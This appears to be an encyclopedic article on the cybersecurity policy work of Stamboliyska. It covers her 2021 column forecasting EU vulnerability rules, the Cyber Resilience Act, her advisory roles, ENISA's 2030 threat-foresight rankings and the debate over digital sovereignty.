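In April 2021, the American trade publication *SC Magazine* ran a column by Stamboliyska and Tarah Wheeler, a cybersecurity fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, under a headline about expected new regulations on vulnerabilities. *Remember GDPR?* (Stamboliyska and Wheeler, 2021) started from guidelines on managing vulnerabilities that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, had issued that February.

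They argued that companies should take the guidelines as seriously as the GDPR, because binding rules were on the way. Most organisations had ignored the GDPR until a few months before it applied, "and then everyone panicked". Nobody can eliminate all vulnerabilities, so every organisation needs a programme to find and fix them. They thought governments were acting too slowly and that the guidelines would probably reach companies as international good practice before national laws caught up.

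By the two columnists' account, the OECD had reached much the same conclusion about managing vulnerabilities. But its guidelines weren't binding, and both columnists had been among the experts invited to comment, so its support wasn't fully independent. Rules that made companies accept reports from outsiders could also bring more business to YesWeHack, which sold bug bounties and ran disclosure policies for clients. The column named YesWeHack as Stamboliyska's employer at the end but didn't explain what the company sold.

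Some of their examples fit the argument poorly. They cited WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked computers around the world and demanded a ransom, but Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier, so the victims needed to install an update rather than hire people to find new flaws. They also wrote that the shipping company Maersk lost billions to another attack, NotPetya, while Maersk's own estimate was $200 million to $300 million. These cases are good reasons to manage known vulnerabilities, but they are little evidence of the value of finding more.

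The forecast held up well. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security duties for products with digital elements, came into force in December 2024. According to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a presentation by officials and standards bodies (Jones Mourão, Lanfri and colleagues, 2026), manufacturers' reporting duties were to start in September 2026 and most other obligations in December 2027.

Manufacturers now have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to ENISA and a national response team. The regulation requires a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, it also requires a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. This duty doesn't cover a flaw that a bounty hunter finds before any attacker uses it.

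A collection of reports on unfixed flaws would be valuable to spies and criminals. In December 2025 the European Commission adopted rules on when a national team may hold back a notification instead of passing it on.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities without delay, test their products regularly and have a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must tell its developers and share any fix they write. Volunteers who write free software without selling it have no duties under the Act, even if a company builds their code into a product.

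The comparison with the GDPR has lasted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Who Sets the Rules?* (2026) warned American policymakers that other jurisdictions could set the world's standard for product security, as Europe had for privacy. The fines are also on a similar scale. Bugcrowd's *Preparing for the CRA, DORA, and other regulatory earthquakes* gives the maximum as €15 million or 2.5 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is higher. Bugcrowd, a rival of YesWeHack, follows this warning with advice on how companies should prepare.

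In December 2020, four months before the column, the Commission had already proposed a directive that would make every member state name a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure, so the prediction was less daring than it may look. Stamboliyska and Wheeler also expected rules for organisations in general, while the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products. It covers connected sex toys of the kind she tested, but not pacemakers, because medical devices have their own rules. It doesn't cover ordinary websites either, so it wouldn't have applied to the *L'Express* database.

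Small firms may find the duties expensive. While the law was still a draft, a speaker named Nagtegaal told AFCEA, an association for defence and security technology, that the requirements could push small and medium-sized companies out of the market. A disclosure policy can be as simple as a web page and an email address that someone checks, though the company still has to fix what people report. The Act allows manufacturers to offer a bug bounty but doesn't require one, so YesWeHack can use the law to promote its services, but manufacturers don't have to buy them.

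The Act did less for the researchers whose legal position Stamboliyska had wanted to clarify. It gives them someone to contact about a flaw, but no immunity from prosecution for how they found it. Whether they can be prosecuted still depends on each country's criminal law.

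## RS Strategy and advisory work on European digital policy

The founding date of Stamboliyska's own firm, RS Strategy, is unclear, but it already existed in 2013, so it almost certainly predates her time at YesWeHack. It is harder to tell whether she kept it running during her company jobs or returned to it afterwards.

Two undated profiles describe RS Strategy's purpose differently. The ODI's profile presents Stamboliyska as the firm's founder and a specialist in open innovation for the public sector, which means developing new services with outsiders instead of entirely in-house. Puppet describes RS Strategy as an advisory firm that helps entrepreneurs and small and medium-sized companies "navigate uncertainty". Puppet's profile mentions a working group that ENISA recruited in early 2021, so it probably dates from that year or later. The ODI's is probably older, because it fits the period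 when she treated OpenMENA as an RS Strategy project. But the ODI may have emphasized the public-sector work because that was what she taught.

Stamboliyska's work may have changed less than her clients have. The ODI already described her as dedicated to "foreseeing and analysing key industry trends", which is close to what Puppet's small firms would be paying for. A maker of connected thermostats, for example, might want to know its duties under the Cyber Resilience Act and what it would do if its cloud supplier doubled its prices.

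Neither profile names a client of the firm. Puppet lists the World Bank, the OECD, Unesco and the UN's development programme among the organisations Stamboliyska has consulted for. It gives no dates or projects and doesn't make clear whether these organisations hired RS Strategy or her personally.

### Advisory and teaching roles

Puppet lists five outside roles, and the Women's Media Center adds a sixth, a seat on the council of the Women4Cyber Foundation. The evidence for these roles comes from biographies that she probably supplied herself. All six roles involve advising, communication or teaching, and none gives her a vote on EU policy.

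ENISA published the terms of its role. *Foresight on Emerging and Future Cybersecurity Challenges (Recast)* (2021) invited experts to apply by 12 March 2021 for a group of about fifteen. Applicants had to have taken part in a foresight exercise that led to a published report, and to have published something on a "futuristic topic". Members would advise on methods and review drafts, meeting at least four times a year under an ENISA chair. Up to four could serve as rapporteurs, who were responsible for getting the group's reports written and could be paid for this work.

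Puppet calls Stamboliyska both an independent expert and a rapporteur in this group. ENISA's reports thank the group without naming its members, so they don't confirm either title. The group was meant to last up to two years, with a possible extension. It was still reviewing ENISA's work for a report published in March 2024, so the agency probably extended it, but it is unclear whether she stayed.

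She also co-chairs a research committee on the "Governance and Geopolitics of Technology" at Renaissance Numérique, according to Puppet. Renaissance Numérique (2024) describes itself as an independent, non-partisan think tank, created in 2007, with around forty members from universities, companies, law firms and public institutions. A co-chair can influence which questions the members study and what they recommend. In 2026 Renaissance Numérique had three working groups, on protecting children online, the autonomy of strategic infrastructure, and environmental sustainability. None has her committee's name, so the committee may have been a forerunner of the infrastructure group, which covers some of the same subjects, or she may no longer hold the post.

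Stamboliyska has the title of Digital EU Ambassador for the European Commission. These ambassadors help publicise the EU's digital policies and are not diplomats. She is also listed as an external expert to the Innovation Centre at INTERPOL, the international police organisation. The centre helps police forces deal with new technology, and external experts can advise it but have no police powers. Puppet gives no dates for either role.

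The Women4Cyber seat is also undated, but the Women's Media Center profile lists media appearances up to 2021, so the profile dates from that year or later. Both profiles mention her teaching at Sciences Po Paris but don't name her courses. The Puppet profile gives her title as associate lecturer. In France, people with that kind of post usually teach a course or two alongside another job.

### Foresight and the threats of 2030

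Foresight is a structured way to prepare for several possible futures rather than predict one. A forecaster might give a 30 per cent chance that a hospital's main software supplier will suffer a serious attack within five years. In a foresight exercise, the hospital's staff would imagine several versions of the next decade, including one where the supplier is down for a month, and work out what they would need to keep treating patients. The exercise can be useful even if the supplier never fails, because staff might discover, for example, that nobody has printed the emergency phone numbers.

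ENISA's *Foresight Challenges* (2021) set out the agency's method. Its staff and the consulting firm Detecon reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts, all but one from the working group. They described foresight as diagnosing the present, imagining possible futures and deciding what to do about them, either by preparing a reaction to each or by choosing a desirable one and working out the steps towards it. Few people in cybersecurity used such methods. ENISA's *Step Towards Foresight on Emerging Cybersecurity Challenges* explained that the field tends to look at short-term threats and needs help with longer-term planning.

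ENISA first used the method in 2022, in an exercise it said took eight months. Mattioli, Malatras and colleagues (2023) described the process in *Identifying Emerging Cyber Security Threats and Challenges for 2030*. The team collected political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental trends, and experts rated each from one to five for impact and likelihood. The leading trends then went into five scenarios. One, "More data, less control", combined devices that nobody regularly updates, decisions based on automated analysis, and police who struggle to read encrypted data.

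Small groups of cybersecurity experts each took a scenario, invented characters who lived in it and wrote a short science fiction story about them. They then asked how an attacker could exploit that world. Together, the groups identified 21 threats. Each threat was scored for likelihood, impact, novelty and whether ENISA had written about it before. The team included novelty to draw attention to lesser-known threats.

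"Artificial intelligence abuse" came tenth. It covers attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting their training data, and attackers' use of AI, for example to search personal data and write more convincing fraudulent messages. Mattioli and colleagues imagined a foreign government tampering with a police algorithm before an election so that it singled out particular groups and set off protests.

AI's tenth place understates its importance in the exercise, because it also featured in other entries. Deepfakes (convincing fake videos or recordings of people) were central to the disinformation campaigns in second place, and AI-assisted cyberattacks ranked 16th. Merging these entries would have produced a different list from the same expert opinions.

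### The 2024 revision

Mattioli and Malatras (2024), in *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030*, reported on a second round. This time ENISA used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, get feedback on the group's answers and can revise their own. The aim is to stop one confident person from steering the group, as can happen in a meeting. ENISA invited 33 experts in the autumn of 2023. Of these, 24 took part, and 13 completed the whole survey and added comments. Ten experts then met online to review the trends and scenarios.

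The table shows every threat that made the top ten in either round.

| Threat | Rank in 2022 | Rank in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised software components | 1 | 1 |
| Advanced disinformation campaigns | 2 | 7 |
| Digital surveillance and loss of privacy | 3 | 5 |
| Human error and old systems in connected infrastructure | 4 | 3 |
| Attacks using data from smart devices | 5 | 12 |
| Poorly understood and controlled space infrastructure | 6 | 11 |
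| Advanced hybrid threats, which combine cyberattacks with other methods | 7 | 8 |
| Skills shortage | 8 | 2 |
| Dependence on cross-border technology providers | 9 | 6 |
| Abuse of AI | 10 | 9 |
| Unpatched and out-of-date systems | 15 | 4 |
| Damage to digital infrastructure from natural disasters | 20 | 10 |

Some of the movement may come from a change in the scoring. The 2024 ranking multiplied impact by likelihood and left out novelty. Staff shortages and missing updates are very familiar security problems, so they would probably have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. But the experts also rated the impact of the skills shortage higher than before. Participants could choose not to rate some threats, including the two newcomers to the top ten, so the scores for those two may come from fewer people.

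AI abuse rose because the experts thought it more likely than they had in 2022. Mattioli and Malatras found this unsurprising given the wide coverage of new AI applications, but more coverage of AI isn't evidence that more people are abusing it. AI abuse also made the top ten only narrowly, scoring 13.22 out of a possible 25 against 12.52 for the threat in 11th place. Assuming all 24 participants rated it, it would have dropped out of the top ten if six of them had marked it one point less likely.

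AI-assisted cyberattacks stayed in 16th place. The survey closed in October 2023, so neither ranking is a good guide to the risks from AI systems released since then.

### Whether the rankings can be checked

Nobody will be able to tell in 2030 whether these rankings were right, because a likelihood of 3.86 out of five isn't a probability and there is no agreed point at which "abuse of AI" has happened. A forecast that can be scored needs a definite event, a deadline and a probability. An example would be a 20 per cent chance that a corrupted software component cuts off electricity to 100,000 people in the EU before the end of 2030. One such forecast proves little, but if someone makes a hundred of them at 20 per cent, about twenty of the events should happen.

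Mattioli and Malatras measured how far the experts agreed, but experts can agree and still be wrong. They were also unlikely to get the list badly wrong, because many of the threats were already serious when they wrote it. In 2020, for example, attackers used a compromised update from the software company SolarWinds to get into its customers' systems, two years before ENISA put that kind of attack at the top of the list.

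In a booklet on the exercise, ENISA accepted that it can't foresee the future but wrote of a "duty to anticipate emerging trends and patterns", because current defences may not suit future attacks. In *Cybersecurity Threats Fast-Forward 2030*, ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, called any insight into the future "our best insurance plan". The team also listed topics for the agency's future work under each leading threat. For compromised software components, these included coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which Stamboliyska had promoted at YesWeHack, and lists of the components inside each product.

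This argument supports the scenarios well. Like the hospital's missing phone numbers, a gap in the EU's defences is worth finding even if the scenario that exposed it never happens. The argument is less convincing for the rankings, because an agency that spends more on the second threat than on the ninth is relying on the scores being roughly right, which is a kind of prediction. ENISA could keep the scenarios and add a few questions precise enough to check later.

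Stamboliyska's own contribution can't be separated from the group's because the 2021, 2023 and 2024 reports don't credit any particular idea or passage to her. Their acknowledgements thank the working group as a whole, and the named authors and editors are ENISA staff and consultants. If she was a member throughout, she may have given an interview, joined the workshops or commented on drafts.

### Digital sovereignty and the AI Act

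One trend in the 2022 exercise was governments' growing dependence on private technology companies, often on a single one. That dependence is central to the debate about digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or the EU to choose the technology it depends on. EU texts also use the term "strategic autonomy", which is the one used in Stamboliyska's biographies.

There is much less agreement on what sovereignty requires. Rikap (2025), an economist at University College London, defines it as democratic control by states and their people over the technologies essential to their lives and self-government. On her account, Europeans need to be able to understand and develop these technologies themselves, not just have access to them.

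Moraitis, who handles government affairs for Microsoft in Greece and several neighbouring markets, takes a narrower view in *Why Digital Sovereignty Is About Control, Not Location*. He argues that Europe has worried too much about where its data is stored. He focuses on whether an organisation can keep working under pressure, with systems that stay secure and available and can be recovered after an attack.

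Suppose a French hospital keeps its records in a data centre near Lyon that belongs to an American company. The records are in France, which would satisfy someone who cares only about location. If the company has good backups and can restore the system within an hour, the hospital also does well on Moraitis's test. It still fails Rikap's test, because neither the hospital nor the French state could build a replacement, and they have little say over what the company does.

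Moraitis is right that storing data locally is poor protection, since a badly run data centre in Lyon can lose everything to ransomware. But a customer can buy his version of sovereignty from Microsoft, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion. His version also leaves out pressure from the supplier or its government. Rikap's version accounts for this but would cost much more, because Europe would have to develop technology that it can now rent. The hospital could more cheaply keep its records in a format that another supplier could use, though this helps only if there is another supplier worth moving to.

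European governments have endorsed the general aim. Василева (2025) reported in *Bulgaria joins European digital sovereignty summit* that EU member states had jointly drafted a Declaration on European Digital Sovereignty, to be signed around a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025. The declaration's stated purpose is to strengthen Europe's capacity to act in the digital sphere, which is broad enough for both Rikap and Moraitis to accept.

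Stamboliyska's biographies list strategic autonomy and AI among her specialties but do not give her position on digital sovereignty or on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its duties are being phased in (Ho-Dac, *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, 2024). By June 2026, the European Parliament had completed its first reading of amendments to simplify how the Act is applied (Council of the EU, *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil*, 2026).
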